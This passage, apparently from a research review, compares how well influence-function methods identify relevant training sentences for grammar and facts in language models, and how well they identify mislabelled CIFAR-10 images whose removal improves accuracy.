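The researchers then compared each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence with its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, and checked the ten highest-ranked sentences. Up to 86% of the top ten contained the right pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the highest share was 35%. Kronecker-factored curvature was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and plain gradient similarity was the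 weakest.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things a fact connected, such as Paris but not France, while 19% mentioned both. A model can learn from such partial evidence, so ranking these sentences highly isn't necessarily an error.

Sindlinger and colleagues did not delete the highest-ranked sentences and retrain, so the study shows whether influence scores find the relevant data, but not whether changing the weight of that data would have the predicted effect. They also used only one random seed for each setting.

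### Which failures should carry over to wrong labels

In their 2026 study of different influence rankings, Li and colleagues gave 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and trained a ResNet-18. They used 5,000 trusted images to score the training images, removed the worst-scoring 10% and retrained. They varied what the scores measured on the trusted images: the loss, the model's raw score for the true class, or the margin between that raw score and the next highest.

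| Score | Wrong labels among removed images | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, true-class score | 83.1% | +3.20 points |
| LiSSA, margin | 78.1% | +2.21 points |
| TracIn, loss | 53.7% | +1.06 points |

Random removal reduced accuracy. Removing examples with harmful scores can therefore improve a model when those examples are mislabelled, so the weak effects of deletion in the abstention study may not apply to mislabelled data. Abstention examples mostly contain ordinary responses, and many other examples can teach the same behaviour. A randomly flipped label, however, contradicts the trusted data, and few other examples support it.

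The success of representation similarity on language-model tasks may not carry over either. On the noisy CIFAR-10 images, this method, which compares images without using their labels, was barely better than a random order at finding wrong labels.

Low correlations for single removals are also less of a concern for weighting methods. The tests by Bae and colleagues removed one random example at a time, and most such examples have very small effects. A weighting method changes thousands of weights together, and their combined effect can be much larger than the randomness of training. The method also doesn't need an accurate prediction for every example, as long as mislabelled examples tend to get worse scores than correctly labelled ones.

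Errors in the size of the predicted effect should also occur with mislabelled examples. At a flip rate of 40%, removing every mislabelled example is a larger change than any that Koh and colleagues tested. The sum of the scores is then a poor estimate of how much accuracy or loss will improve, even if the ranking is good. These errors affect rules that use the size of a score, such as the exponential rule, more than they affect removal. The formula is more accurate for smaller weight reductions, but their effect can fade if the model trains until it fits every example.

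The problems with finished models should carry over too, because memorisation shrinks the gradients of mislabelled examples. The choice of layers and of what to measure on the trusted set also matters for wrong labels. Replacing the loss with the true-class score tripled TracIn's accuracy gain, but it made LiSSA worse at finding wrong labels overall. TracIn may have improved because the loss gradient shrinks on trusted images that the model already fits, while the gradient of the raw class score need not. Li and colleagues could compare these choices because they knew which labels were wrong, but someone with a naturally noisy dataset would need a separate set of checked examples to do so.

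Systematic labelling mistakes probably have more in common with the grammatical patterns and facts than random flips do. If thousands of images of one dog breed carry the name of another, a model trained without a few of them will still learn the mistake from the rest. Individual scores can miss this overlap. If the right labels are known, relabelling the images may work better than down-weighting them because the model can then learn the right answer from them, which is also why rewriting had larger effects than deletion.
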